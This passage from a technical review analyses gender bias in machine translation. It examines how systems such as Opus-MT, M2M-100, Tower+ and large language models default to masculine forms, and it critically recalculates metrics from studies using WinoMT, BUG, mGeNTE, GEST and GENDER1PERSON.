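With a 20-point difference between the shares, M2M-100's estimated accuracy in Czech gives (0.92 − 0.26) × 0.20, or about 13 points. Its measured ΔS was 20.4, so the masculine default could account for more than half of it. For Opus-MT in Czech, the same calculation gives only eight of 23.6 points. Opus-MT probably relies on stereotypes more than M2M-100 does, and by a wider margin than the three-point difference in ΔS suggests.

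Levy and colleagues also published Balanced BUG, a subset of 25,844 sentences with equal numbers of men and women and of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical roles. Using it would have reduced these problems, but the published translation scores are for the full dataset.

### Sentences with several pronouns

ΔS was positive even for sentences with only one pronoun, and it rose with the number of pronouns. Levy and colleagues suggest that the systems rely more on stereotypes when a sentence has more pronouns because its grammar is more complex. This is plausible, since a sentence with both *he* and *she* requires the system to match each pronoun to the right person.

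Labelling errors could produce the same pattern. Extra pronouns in a sentence give the search more chances to link an occupation to the wrong pronoun. If the English doesn't specify the physician's gender, a system that translates the word as masculine will be marked correct when the label is stereotypical and wrong when it is anti-stereotypical. Each such mislabelled sentence tends to increase ΔS, even though the translation doesn't contradict the English. Repeating the analysis on sentences with human-checked labels would help separate the two explanations.

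The distance between the occupation and the pronoun is a less likely cause of the positive ΔS in general, because it averages 6.4 words in the stereotypical sentences and 6.3 in the anti-stereotypical ones.

### Wikipedia and medical texts

The results also varied by text source. The three sources differ in their share of men and in how many sentences are labelled neutral and therefore excluded from ΔS.

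| Source | Sentences | About men | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 80,045 | 80% | 7% |
| PubMed (medical abstracts) | 24,307 | 66% | 68% |
| Covid-19 research papers | 4,067 | 63% | 59% |

A system that always used the masculine would score 80% on the Wikipedia sentences and 66% on the PubMed ones, so lower accuracy on the PubMed sentences would not necessarily mean that medical abstracts are harder to translate. Wikipedia supplies almost three quarters of the dataset and has an even larger influence on ΔS because few of its sentences are neutral.

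Unexpectedly, M2M-100 had a negative ΔS on PubMed, meaning that it was more accurate on anti-stereotypical sentences. It also had low accuracy and a high ΔG on these texts, so Levy and colleagues think poor translation of scientific language is a more likely cause than a preference for anti-stereotypical forms, such as feminine nouns for engineers.

A masculine default could also explain it. If many of the PubMed sentences that count towards ΔS are about nurses, most of the stereotypical ones will be about women and most of the anti-stereotypical ones about men. A system that translates nearly every nurse as a man would then do better on the anti-stereotypical sentences. This would fit M2M-100's high ΔG, but confirming it would require counting the occupations in the PubMed sentences.

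## Opus-MT and M2M-100 when the English leaves gender open

WinoMT and BUG mainly test whether a system translates a known gender correctly, so they are less useful for ambiguous sentences like *The mechanic called to inform someone that they had completed the repair*. Staliūnaitė and colleagues therefore measured how much a system's output varies when it translates the same sentence many times. They tested Opus-MT, M2M-100 and Tower+ in Spanish, French, Ukrainian and Russian.

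The unexpected main result is that the two older systems, Opus-MT and M2M-100, were less accurate in the Slavic languages when the English specified a gender, but seemed to behave better there when it did not.

### Measuring variation over 128 translations

A translation system normally outputs only its most probable translation. Sampling, which picks each token at random according to its probability, also produces the alternatives. In Spanish translations of a sentence about a protester, an ideal system would nearly always write *la* if the English had *she*, and *el* and *la* equally often if it had *they*. In a preliminary check, Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that the probabilities of *el* and *la* were more even with *she* than with *they*, the opposite of the ideal pattern.

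Their main measure works as follows:

1. The system produces 128 sampled translations of a sentence.
2. A second network converts each translation into a vector. The similarity S of two translations is 1 if they are identical and lower if they differ.
3. The surprisal I of a translation y is high if few of the other samples (y′) resemble it.
4. The average surprisal is the similarity-sensitive entropy H, which is higher when the translations vary more.

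I(y) = −log (average of S(y, y′) over the samples)

H = average of I(y) over the samples

Suppose half of the samples are masculine, half are feminine, and they are otherwise identical. If the similarity between the two halves counts as zero, each sample has an average similarity of 0.5, and the entropy is −log₂ 0.5 = 1. If the similarity is 0.5, the entropy is only 0.42. The researchers raised S to a power to adjust how much small differences count, and chose the power that made the entropy follow the gender of the nouns most closely. (They do not give the base of the logarithm, but the published scores fit base 2, in which 128 samples can score at most 7.)

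They also calculated gender entropy, which ignores everything except the gender of the occupation noun.

The relative entropy, ΔH, compares sentences with a known gender and sentences with an open one:

ΔH = (H unambiguous − H ambiguous) / ((H unambiguous + H ambiguous) / 2)

It ranges from −2 to 2. A system should vary more when gender is open, so a negative value is better. The table applies the formula to four imaginary systems, using gender entropy.

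| Imaginary system | "he" | "she" | "they" | ΔH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the pronoun and splits evenly for "they" | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Follows the pronoun and writes the masculine for "they" | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Always writes the masculine | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Writes the masculine, except for a third of its translations with "she" | 0 | 0.92 | 0 | 2 |

The second and third systems have identical entropies, although one translates every woman correctly and the other none, so ΔH is informative only alongside gender accuracy. It also doesn't show which gender a system favours, because a system that always chose the feminine for *they* would score the same as one that always chose the masculine. In *Assumed Identities*, Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues propose a different measure for ambiguous occupations, GRAPE, which uses probabilities.

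The sampling method also affects the results. Staliūnaitė and colleagues give a cutoff of 0.2, which would exclude any token with a probability below 20%. A feminine article with a probability of 15% would then never appear in the 128 samples, so a strong preference for the masculine would look like complete certainty.

### The mechanic and the courier

The table gives the entropy of Opus-MT's translations of the sentence about the mechanic. The last row is calculated from the other three, using the average of the "he" and "she" entropies as the unambiguous entropy.

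| Pronoun in the English | Spanish | French | Ukrainian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "he" | 0.75 | 0.00 | 2.41 | 0.33 |
| "she" | 1.64 | 0.53 | 2.75 | 0.00 |
| "they" | 0.74 | 0.00 | 2.38 | 0.37 |
| ΔH | 0.47 | 2.00 | 0.08 | −0.77 |

With *he* and *they*, the noun was masculine in every sample in all four languages. With *she*, 43 of the 128 Spanish samples had a feminine noun, and that split alone would give an entropy of 0.92. The Spanish score is 0.89 higher with *she* than with *he*, so here the measure captures the variation in gender well.

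Russian has by far the best ΔH in the table, but the noun was masculine in every sampled translation of this sentence, whether the English pronoun was *he*, *she* or *they*. The entropies of 0.33 and 0.37 therefore probably come mostly from differences in wording.

Opus-MT's Russian translations about the female courier show why the researchers did not rely on gender entropy alone. Only the verb varied in gender, so the gender entropy was zero, but the similarity-sensitive entropy was 0.65. Gender entropy can miss real variation in gender, but the similarity-sensitive measure also includes variation unrelated to gender.

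### Gender accuracy when the English settles it

Staliūnaitė and colleagues also measured gender accuracy on WinoMT. Each cell gives accuracy on the stereotypical sentences, followed by accuracy on the anti-stereotypical ones.

| System | Spanish | French | Ukrainian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus-MT | 68.0 / 52.1 | 64.3 / 46.6 | 45.3 / 34.2 | 48.6 / 33.3 |
| M2M-100 | 70.8 / 51.2 | 61.7 / 47.6 | 47.8 / 36.8 | 48.5 / 36.8 |
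| Tower+ | 86.9 / 88.1 | 75.8 / 75.1 | 57.6 / 59.0 | 51.4 / 52.7 |

The researchers' main table gives the first number in each cell as the accuracy on all unambiguous sentences. This is probably a mistake, because their appendix has the same figure for stereotypical and unambiguous sentences in every row. The average of the two numbers is a better estimate:

| System | Spanish | French | Ukrainian | Russian |
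|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus-MT | 60% | 55% | 40% | 41% |
| M2M-100 | 61% | 55% | 42% | 43% |
| Tower+ | 87% | 75% | 58% | 52% |

Opus-MT and M2M-100 are within three points of each other in every language, and both are much less accurate in Ukrainian and Russian. In Russian, default-masculine nouns account for part of the difference.

Tower+ has almost no stereotype gap. In Spanish its accuracy is high in both groups, so this is a real improvement. In Russian its accuracy is close to 50%, so the small gap could reflect a masculine default.

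To check whether entropy-based measures reflect bias, the researchers compared the surprisal of correct and incorrect human translations. A system with a better grasp of gender should find *la mecánica* less surprising than *el mecánico* if the English has *she*. They calculated the relative difference, ΔI, with the same formula as ΔH:

ΔI = (I correct − I incorrect) / ((I correct + I incorrect) / 2)

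Across 16 combinations of system and language, ΔI correlated with gender accuracy at −0.84, while ordinary log probabilities showed no correlation. Opus-MT had a ΔI of −0.10 in Spanish and 0.00 in Russian, so in Russian it showed no preference for the correct gender. The correlation validates ΔI for unambiguous sentences, but it does not validate ΔH, the measure used for ambiguous ones.

The researchers do not say which size of M2M-100 they used. They mention only a single graphics processor with an NVIDIA TU102 chip. At four bytes per parameter, the 418-million-parameter version takes up about 1.7 gigabytes and the 1.2-billion version about 4.8, so either would fit in its memory. The 12-billion version would need about 48, so they are unlikely to have used it. On BUG, the smallest M2M-100 had a much stronger masculine default than Opus-MT, but here the two models are about equally accurate,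 which weakly suggests that the researchers used the 1.2-billion version.

The quality scores are also uncertain. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos, 2025), an earlier version of the study, gave M2M-100 much lower COMET scores than the published version did. The published version also has two sets of COMET scores for Tower+.

| COMET | Spanish | French | Ukrainian | Russian |
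|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus-MT, both versions | 84.9 | 83.6 | 70.8 | 79.4 |
| M2M-100, earlier version | 72.1 | 73.1 | 52.9 | 58.6 |
| M2M-100, published version | 84.5 | 83.9 | 76.5 | 80.5 |
| Tower+, main table | 89.1 | 89.8 | 92.3 | 90.9 |
| Tower+, appendix | 86.9 | 86.6 | 86.7 | 87.5 |

The appendix scores for Tower+ match the averages of the individual test sets listed beside them, so they are probably the correct ones. M2M-100's gender accuracy and entropies did not change between versions, even though its COMET scores rose by 11 to 24 points. Either the error affected only the quality evaluation, or the researchers corrected the translations without rerunning the gender tests.

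### The reversal between Slavic and Romance languages

Each cell gives the similarity-sensitive entropy for unambiguous sentences, the entropy for ambiguous ones, and ΔH.

| System | Spanish | French | Ukrainian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus-MT | 1.23 / 1.12 / 0.09 | 1.79 / 1.43 / 0.22 | 1.96 / 2.16 / −0.10 | 1.56 / 1.68 / −0.07 |
| M2M-100 | 1.79 / 1.45 / 0.21 | 3.22 / 2.78 / 0.15 | 2.05 / 2.28 / −0.11 | 1.83 / 2.29 / −0.22 |
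| Tower+ | 1.67 / 1.82 / −0.09 | 2.72 / 3.46 / −0.24 | 4.12 / 4.85 / −0.16 | 3.15 / 3.63 / −0.14 |

Opus-MT and M2M-100 varied more in Ukrainian and Russian when the English left gender open, as they should, but less in Spanish and French. Tower+ varied more in all four languages.

These ΔH values are recalculated from the entropies, because the published ones do not follow the formula. For the two older systems, the published values match the difference divided by the unambiguous entropy instead of by the average of the two entropies, which changes them little. For Tower+, they are undivided differences, which makes its results look much stronger than they are. Its published ΔH in French is −0.74, but the recalculated value is −0.24. Staliūnaitė and colleagues conclude that Tower+ is the least biased system. After recalculation, it is still the only one with a negative ΔH in every language,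 but M2M-100 scores better in Russian (−0.22 against −0.14).

It is also unclear which sentences the researchers counted as ambiguous. They describe versions of the same sentence with *he*, *she* and *they*. However, their accuracy on "ambiguous" sentences appears to cover all 720 sentences from Winogender, only 240 of which have *they*. For Opus-MT in Spanish, the published accuracies fit this exactly:

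(1,584 × 67.95 + 1,584 × 52.10 + 720 × 33.96) / 3,888 = 55.20

The result matches the published accuracy for all of WinoMT. The same calculation works for every system and language except Tower+ in Russian, where one figure is probably a typo. If the researchers grouped the sentences the same way when they measured entropy, two thirds of the "ambiguous" sentences specified a gender, and the two groups also differed in content.

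Another analysis in the same study avoids this problem by dividing each sentence's entropy by the average for the *he*, *she* and *they* versions of that sentence. For Opus-MT, open gender raised this ratio by 0.06 in Ukrainian and 0.35 in Russian, and lowered it by 0.18 in Spanish and 0.29 in French. M2M-100 showed the same pattern except in French, where the ratio rose by 0.06. So the reversal probably doesn't result only from how the researchers grouped the sentences.

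### Less bias or a less certain model

The reversal disappears when only the noun's gender counts. The table gives gender entropy for unambiguous sentences first, then for ambiguous ones. The researchers do not report it for Tower+.

| System | Spanish | French | Ukrainian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus-MT | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.23 / 0.08 | 0.20 / 0.14 | 0.12 / 0.03 |
| M2M-100 | 0.25 / 0.09 | 0.25 / 0.17 | 0.18 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.10 |

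In all four languages, both systems varied the noun's gender less when the English left it open. Opus-MT's entropy for ambiguous Russian sentences is close to zero, so it almost always chose the same gender. That gender must usually have been masculine, since Opus-MT's Russian nouns are rarely feminine even when they refer to women.

Part of the reversal could still be real, because Slavic verbs can vary in gender too. A Russian system might always write *механик* but alternate between *сказал* and *сказала* ("said"). The mechanic and courier sentences are evidence that the similarity-sensitive measure can pick up both this variation and unrelated differences in wording. Counting the gender of the verbs in the 128 samples would show how much each contributes, but Staliūnaitė and colleagues report no such count.

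Most of the entropy probably has little to do with gender. An even split between masculine and feminine sentences adds at most 1 to the score, but M2M-100 scored about 3 in French, and Tower+ more than 4 in Ukrainian. The power applied to S may also have differed between languages. A higher power makes small differences in wording count almost as much as entirely different sentences. Correct human translations had an average surprisal of 8 for Opus-MT in Spanish and 148 in Ukrainian, a gap that is hard to explain by translation quality.

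Sentences with *they* are also harder to translate. On the 100 WinoMT sentences with professional translations, Opus-MT's COMET score was 9 to 11 points lower for ambiguous sentences than for unambiguous ones, even when scored against the better-fitting of the two human versions. One likely reason is that *they* can be singular or plural. If either the mechanic or several people could have completed the repair, a system's translations would vary more, however it handled gender. But the drop was about as large in Spanish and French as in Ukrainian and Russian, so it does not explain the difference between the two pairs of languages.

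The older systems' poorer translation into Slavic languages does not fully explain the results either. They do score lower in these languages on news texts, but on the 100 WinoMT sentences with a known gender, Opus-MT had similar scores in Spanish (84.6), Ukrainian (84.1) and Russian (85.6). The researchers also divided the translations into three groups by COMET score. Where variation increased with open gender, the increase was usually largest in the best translations. If poor translation were the cause, one would expect the increase to be largest in the worst.

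This evidence is limited because it comes from only 100 sentences per language and relies on automatic quality scores, which can themselves favour a gender. *Watching the Watchers* (2025) found that when the source does not specify gender, metrics that estimate quality without a human translation give masculine translations higher scores and neutral translations lower ones. The COMET version used here compares the output with a human translation, so it may be less affected.

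The reversal is weak evidence that Opus-MT and M2M-100 are less biased in Slavic languages. The nouns default to the masculine in all four languages, and the extra variation in Ukrainian and Russian could come from verbs, wording or the meaning of *they*.

### A debiased Opus-MT

Staliūnaitė and colleagues also tested Opus-MT after applying a method that Iluz and colleagues published in 2024. The method alters the encoder's vectors for occupation words so that a word like "mechanic" is no longer associated with either gender. It applies only to occupations that the system represents as a single token. The table gives scores before and after the change.

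| | Spanish | French | Ukrainian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender accuracy on all of WinoMT | 55.20 → 55.69 | 52.05 → 52.98 | 38.65 → 38.95 | 39.50 → 39.50 |
| Gender entropy, ambiguous sentences | 0.13 → 0.16 | 0.08 → 0.09 | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| ΔH, recalculated | 0.09 → 0.09 | 0.22 → 0.11 | −0.10 → −0.08 | −0.07 → 0.08 |

The change had little effect on accuracy and almost none on translation quality. Staliūnaitė and colleagues report the expected improvement in ΔH for Spanish and French, but only the French improvement is large enough to matter. In Russian, the two measures again gave conflicting results for the same translations. ΔH became worse, although the nouns varied slightly more when gender was open.

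These small effects suggest that the encoder's association between occupations and genders is only part of the problem. The decoder has also learned which gendered words are common in the target language, and the method does not change the decoder.

The share of masculine nouns fell most in Ukrainian, by 8.4%, compared with 0.9–2.5% in the other languages. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that Opus-MT had less Ukrainian training text, which made the model less stable and easier to change. Yet accuracy rose by only 0.3 points, and accuracy on anti-stereotypical sentences did not rise at all. If most of the new feminine nouns had referred to women, both figures should have risen by several points. Many of these nouns probably referred to men or were forms that the scoring software could not classify.

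The mechanic sentence is an extreme case. The number of samples that the researchers counted as feminine rose from 72 to all 128 with *she* and from none to all 128 with *they*, where the method replaced a complete masculine default with a complete feminine one. The form counted as feminine was again the doubtful *механіка*. In Spanish, the count with *she* rose only from 43 to 55, and with *they* every noun remained masculine.

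The published entropies for this sentence do not support the researchers' claim that their measure flags the Ukrainian overuse of feminine forms as increased bias.

| Ukrainian, mechanic sentence | "he" | "she" | "they" | ΔH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus-MT | 2.41 | 2.75 | 2.38 | 0.08 |
| Debiased Opus-MT | 1.57 | 2.05 | 2.03 | −0.11 |

The entropy for *they* fell, but less than it did for *he* and *she*. The debiased system therefore improved as measured by the formula, even though it now translated every mechanic of unknown gender with a form counted as feminine.

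### Sentences from the European Parliament

WinoMT's occupations were chosen for their stereotypes, and its sentences are artificial. For comparison, Staliūnaitė and colleagues used mGeNTE, a set of sentences from European Parliament debates. Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) prepared it for Spanish, German, Italian and Greek in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, with 1,500 sentences for each language. Half specify a gender, as in "I trust the Commissioner will promise that he will exercise extra vigilance", and half leave it open, as in "Pensioners are in favour of strengthening criminal law". The set has no Slavic languages, so it cannot be used to check the reversal.

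The table gives gender accuracy on the unambiguous sentences, followed by ΔH.

| System | Spanish | German | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus-MT | 60.4% / −0.02 | 69.2% / 0.01 | 64.4% / 0.04 |
| Debiased Opus-MT | 60.7% / −0.01 | 68.9% / 0.01 | 64.4% / 0.19 |
| M2M-100 | 60.5% / 0.06 | 68.5% / −0.06 | 66.0% / 0.10 |
| Tower+ | 67.5% / −0.08 | 79.9% / −0.26 | 74.0% / −0.08 |

Opus-MT and M2M-100 were again about equally accurate, and their variation changed little when the English left gender open. Every system was most accurate in German. Tower+ had the most favourable ΔH in German, but at least one of its other two results is doubtful, because the Spanish and Italian rows contain the same two entropies (3.77 and 4.08) and one row is probably a copy of the other.

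The debiasing method brought no improvement here, and ΔH became clearly worse in Italian. Staliūnaitė and colleagues attribute the generally smaller effects on mGeNTE to its lack of stereotyped occupations, which is plausible for the two older systems. For Tower+, they compare a maximum of 0.25 on mGeNTE with 0.74 on WinoMT, but the second figure is a plain difference. With the same formula for both, the maximums are 0.26 on mGeNTE and 0.24 on WinoMT.

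ΔH is also harder to interpret on mGeNTE because the ambiguous and unambiguous sentences are not versions of the same sentence. Longer or more complicated sentences in one half would change ΔH. High entropy can also be a sign of poor translation. In Greek, Tower+ had entropies of 6.74 and 6.99, close to the maximum of 7, so nearly every sample counted as a completely different sentence. Its COMET score was 66.2, compared with 78.4 for Opus-MT.

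The surprisal results for mGeNTE are not usable. ΔI cannot exceed 2, but the published value for Tower+ is 4.53 in Spanish and above 2 in the other three languages.

### Which gender newer systems choose

Entropy measures how much translations vary, but not which gender a system uses more often. In *GENDEROUS*, Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025) counted the genders directly. They wrote 480 sentences like *The clever assistant finished the work*, with no pronoun to show gender, and had Google Translate, DeepL, GPT-4o and EuroLLM translate them into German, Spanish, Dutch and Greek. Native or near-native speakers of each target language then labelled the translations.

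On average, 73.5% of the Spanish translations and 67% of the German ones were masculine. German had the most feminine translations, at 17%. GPT-4o used the masculine most often, in 80% of its Spanish translations. Occupations held mostly by men or by both sexes were masculine in 87–93% of cases across German, Spanish and Greek, whatever the adjective. Only occupations held mostly by women varied much, and "pleasant" and "shy" made masculine translations of these less likely. Opus-MT showed the same pattern in Italian on WinoMT, with a general masculine default and exceptions for stereotypically female occupations.

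Dutch was different, although it is a Germanic language like German. Between 60% and 75% of its translations were neutral, because many Dutch occupation nouns can refer to a person of any gender. German requires a choice between *der* and *die* for most of the same nouns, so the difference comes largely from grammar and vocabulary.

Hackenbuchner and colleagues also tested 30 sentences with *their*, as in *The assistant finished their work*, and counted only neutral translations as correct. Each cell shows the percentage of masculine translations, then the percentage of neutral ones.

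| System | German | Spanish | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepL | 53 / 7 | 77 / 0 | 70 / 7 |
| Google Translate | 53 / 3 | 83 / 0 | 73 / 0 |
| GPT-4o | 83 / 0 | 87 / 0 | 23 / 70 |
| EuroLLM | 57 / 7 | 73 / 0 | 63 / 17 |

In Dutch, three of the systems produced far fewer neutral translations when the English included *their*. They probably translated it as *zijn* ("his"), which made a neutral sentence masculine.

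*ConGA* (2026) likewise found that two recent models defaulted to the masculine when the English did not indicate gender, and rarely used the feminine. Newer systems therefore still have the same default as Opus-MT and M2M-100, even when they translate much better.

### Neutral translations

A system can also avoid choosing a gender by using gender-neutral wording. For "pensioners", mGeNTE's neutral translations include German *die Menschen in Rente* ("people in retirement") and Italian *le persone pensionate* ("retired people"). There is seldom one obvious neutral wording. When three professionals rewrote the same sentences, all three agreed in only 9–15% of cases, depending on the language.

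Savoldi and colleagues asked five open language models, with 8 to 72 billion parameters, to say whether the English specified a gender and to translate it with gendered or neutral wording accordingly. The models reliably recognised when the English left gender open, whatever the target language, but often wrote a gendered translation anyway. They were best at neutral translation in German and worst in Italian and Greek. The Italian result is surprising because the models otherwise translated into Italian about as well as into German and Spanish. Savoldi and colleagues suggest that inclusive language may be more common in German texts, but they did not test this.

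Larger models generally did better, and clear guidelines helped. Qwen 2.5, with 72 billion parameters, did best. Its own label of "neutral" had about the same influence on its neutral translations as on its gendered ones, so recognising that gender is open is not enough to make a model translate neutrally.

*Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice* (Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo, 2025) examines how systems from the 2024 WMT competition translated adjectives into Czech and Spanish. The adjectives appeared in short dialogues where a character says something like "I think I'm awkward", followed by *he said*, *she said* or *they said*. Both languages have some adjectives with one form for men and women, such as Spanish *arrogante*, so a neutral translation was often easy. The table averages the published results over 18 Czech and 15 Spanish systems.

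| Adjectives | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech, "he" or "she" | 41% | 39% | 20% |
| Czech, "they" | 59% | 18% | 23% |
| Spanish, "he" or "she" | 35% | 25% | 40% |
| Spanish, "they" | 51% | 11% | 38% |

With *they*, the masculine share rose by 18 percentage points in Czech and 15 in Spanish, and the feminine share fell by almost as much. Spanish had more neutral adjectives throughout, but using *they* did not produce more of them. Among the adjectives that showed gender, 76% were masculine in Czech and 82% in Spanish, so the masculine default was not stronger in the Slavic language.

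Only three systems, all translating into Czech, produced a clearly higher share of neutral translations in response to *they*, with increases of seven or eight points, mainly by using adjectives that have one form for both genders. One was Unbabel-Tower, a 70-billion-parameter system from the company behind Tower+, whose neutral share rose by only two points in Spanish. When the dialogue left gender open through "I" or "you" instead of *they*, no system's neutral share rose by more than three points in either language.

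## The speaker's gender in Slavic translations

A system translating into a Slavic language often has to assign the speaker a gender that the source text doesn't specify. A man or a woman can say *I bought a phone* in English, but a Russian man says *я купил телефон* and a Russian woman says *я купила телефон*. Polish (*kupiłem / kupiłam*) and Serbian (*kupio sam / kupila sam*) require the same choice, while Spanish *compré*, French *j'ai acheté* and German *ich habe gekauft* are the same for all speakers.

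### Sentences that force a choice

The Slavic past tense developed from a participle, a verb form that agrees with the subject as an adjective does. Serbian still combines the participle with a form of "to be" (*sam*, "am"), which Russian has dropped.

Translating "I was tired" into Spanish also requires a choice between *estaba cansado* (masculine) and *estaba cansada* (feminine), because the adjective shows the speaker's gender. German *ich war müde* is the same for every speaker. The speaker's gender appears mainly in German nouns, such as the feminine *Lehrerin* in *ich bin Lehrerin* ("I am a teacher").

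The Slavic languages also differ in where they mark the speaker's gender. Bulgarian has kept an older past tense that shows person but not gender, so *купих* ("I bought") works for any speaker, but the perfect *купил съм / купила съм* ("I have bought") marks gender. Slovenian marks it even in the future, as in *kupil bom / kupila bom* ("I will buy"). Slovak speakers usually have to choose a masculine or feminine form to say "I like". The table gives the number of such choices in common translations of four short sentences.

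| Target language | I bought a phone | I was tired | I arrived yesterday | I like music | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovak | kúpil / kúpila | unavený / unavená | prišiel / prišla | rád / rada | 4 |
| Russian | купил / купила | устал / устала | приехал / приехала | люблю | 3 |
| Polish | kupiłem / kupiłam | zmęczony / zmęczona | przyjechałem / przyjechałam | lubię | 3 |
| Serbian | kupio / kupila | umoran / umorna | stigao / stigla | volim | 3 |
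| French | ai acheté | fatigué / fatiguée | arrivé / arrivée | aime | 2 |
| Italian | ho comprato | stanco / stanca | arrivato / arrivata | mi piace | 2 |
| Bulgarian | купих | уморен / уморена | пристигнах | обичам | 1 |
| Spanish | compré | cansado / cansada | llegué | me gusta | 1 |
| German | habe gekauft | müde | bin angekommen | mag | 0 |

A system with the same masculine default in every language would therefore misrepresent women more often in Slovak than in Spanish, and never in these four German sentences.

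Pikuliak, Hrckova and colleagues (2023) made a much larger count in *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders*, using GEST, a set of 3,565 first-person English statements, to test translation into nine Slavic languages. Their software detected the speaker's gender in 3,318 of Google Translate's Slovak translations, 3,010 of the Polish and 2,703 of the Russian. They attribute the lower numbers in Russian, Ukrainian and Belarusian largely to grammar. In a human check, 78% of the translations with no detected gender were neutral. However, the count exaggerates Slovak's lead because the translators who wrote the statements made sure that each one would need a gender in Slovak.

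### Stereotypes about the speaker

Each GEST statement reflects one of 16 stereotypes, seven about women and nine about men. "I like when my hair shines" belongs to "women are beautiful", and "I am the manager of this company" to "men are leaders". Nothing in the English indicates the speaker's gender, so Pikuliak and colleagues look for a pattern over many statements, using two measures:

stereotype rate = pₘ − p_f

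global masculine rate = (pₘ + p_f) / 2

Here pₘ is the share of masculine translations for the male stereotypes, and p_f is the share for the female stereotypes. A system that always uses the masculine form has a stereotype rate of 0 and a global masculine rate of 1.

They tested Google Translate, Amazon Translate, DeepL and Meta's NLLB in as many of the nine languages as each supported, for a total of 32 combinations of system and language. On average, 86% of the translations were masculine for male stereotypes and 70% for female ones, so the stereotype rate was 0.16. The next table shows Google Translate's results, calculated from their figures for the individual stereotypes.

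| Target language | Masculine, female stereotypes | Masculine, male stereotypes | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 57% | 82% | 25 |
| Croatian | 67% | 88% | 21 |
| Slovenian | 68% | 89% | 20 |
| Slovak | 80% | 93% | 13 |
| Ukrainian | 84% | 95% | 10 |
| Czech | 85% | 95% | 10 |
| Serbian | 89% | 97% | 8 |

The ratio between how often Google used the feminine for female and for male stereotypes is more informative than the difference, because the masculine default limits the difference just as it limits ΔS. In Serbian, Google used the feminine for only 11% of the female stereotypes, so the difference could not have exceeded 11 points. The difference was three times as large in Polish as in Serbian, but the ratio was smaller. Feminine forms were 2.4 times as common for female stereotypes as for male ones in Polish, and 3.4 times as common in Serbian. By the ratio, Polish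 had the least stereotyping of the seven languages. The languages varied most in how often Google used the feminine at all.

Grammar does not explain this variation. Croatian and Serbian are mutually intelligible, yet Google used the feminine about three times as often in Croatian. Amazon Translate differed even more between two related languages, with a global masculine rate of 89% in Ukrainian and 43% in Russian. Of the 32 combinations of system and language, only Amazon's Russian used the feminine more often than the masculine. Pikuliak and colleagues found no consistent link between the results and either the branch of the Slavic family or the script.

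The stereotypes ranked in a similar order across all 32 combinations. "Women are beautiful" was the most feminine in 31 of them, and the statements about leaders and professionals were the most masculine. The exception among the male stereotypes was "men are sexual". The systems translated its statements, such as "I like casual sex, no strings attached", with feminine forms about as often as those for some female stereotypes. Pikuliak and colleagues suspect that the systems learned from texts that sexualise women.

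The systems may be reacting to single words more than to the meaning of a statement. Pikuliak and colleagues checked 166 statements that express male stereotypes but contain words like "family", "kids" or "partner". Only 78% of the translations were masculine, halfway between the averages for male and female stereotypes. A statement such as "I did not let my emotions take over" poses the same difficulty, because it denies a female stereotype but contains a word associated with that stereotype.

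*EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025) extends the statements to 29 European languages besides English, including Bulgarian and many non-Slavic languages. The *EuroGEST EMNLP poster* describes about 71,000 machine-translated sentences, at least 1,000 per language, with gender labels that expert translators rated 96% accurate. In the gendered languages, the researchers compare the probabilities a language model assigns to the masculine and feminine versions of the same sentence. In all 24 models they tested, the strongest stereotypes included women as beautiful, empathetic and neat, and men as leaders.

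EuroGEST does not measure translation, although translation software helped to create it. A model that assigns a higher probability to *som emotívna* than to *som emotívny* might still produce the masculine form when translating, because the English source and the instruction to translate also affect its output.

### A thousand product reviews

People write "I" many times in ordinary texts, so *GENDER1PERSON* (Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski, 2025), a test for the 2025 WMT competition, uses whole product reviews. It contains 1,000 English Amazon reviews, 100 from each of ten product categories. Each review has at least ten instances of "I" and no more than 250 words. Forty systems translated the reviews into Russian and 35 into Serbian.

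The scoring has three steps:

1. A script finds past-tense verbs and adjectives that refer to the writer, by looking for a first-person word nearby.
2. It labels a review masculine or feminine if more than 70% of these words have that gender. Other reviews count as mixed, or as having no gender if the script finds no such words.
3. The gender score compares the two groups and ranges from −100 (all feminine) to 100 (all masculine).

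gender score = 100 × (masculine reviews − feminine reviews) / all reviews

In a check by linguists, the script found 95% of the relevant words in Serbian but only 76% in Russian. The missed words have little effect on the final score, because nearly all the words it found were correct and most reviews contain several. Only 1.6% of the Russian translations and 0.5% of the Serbian ones ended up without a gender, so systems almost never accidentally avoid choosing a gender in texts of this length.

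The tested systems included general language models, models tuned for translation and anonymous online services. Opus-MT and M2M-100 were not tested, but NLLB, a similar encoder-decoder model, was. The table shows a selection of the systems.

| System | Type | Russian | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | general language model | 1.7 | −3.2 |
| Claude 4 | general language model | 20.4 | 21.4 |
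| GPT-4.1 | general language model | 23.3 | 20.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | general language model | 54.0 | 62.5 |
| Mistral 7B | general language model | 90.9 | 86.1 |
| Tower+ 9B | tuned for translation | 17.1 | 36.4 |
| Tower+ 72B | tuned for translation | 40.6 | 70.8 |
| ONLINE-B | anonymous service | 46.9 | 3.7 |
| ONLINE-G | anonymous service | 2.3 | 86.7 |
| NLLB | encoder-decoder | 83.6 | not tested |
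| TranssionMT | competition entry | 98.5 | 90.8 |

No system scored below −10 in either language, and seven in each scored between −10 and 10, a range Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski call balanced. NLLB had the third most masculine score in Russian. It translated 896 of the 1,000 writers as men and 60 as women, whereas its Russian translations of the GEST statements were about 65% masculine. The two tests may have used different sizes of NLLB, but the gap also suggests that a system's masculine share depends heavily on the text.

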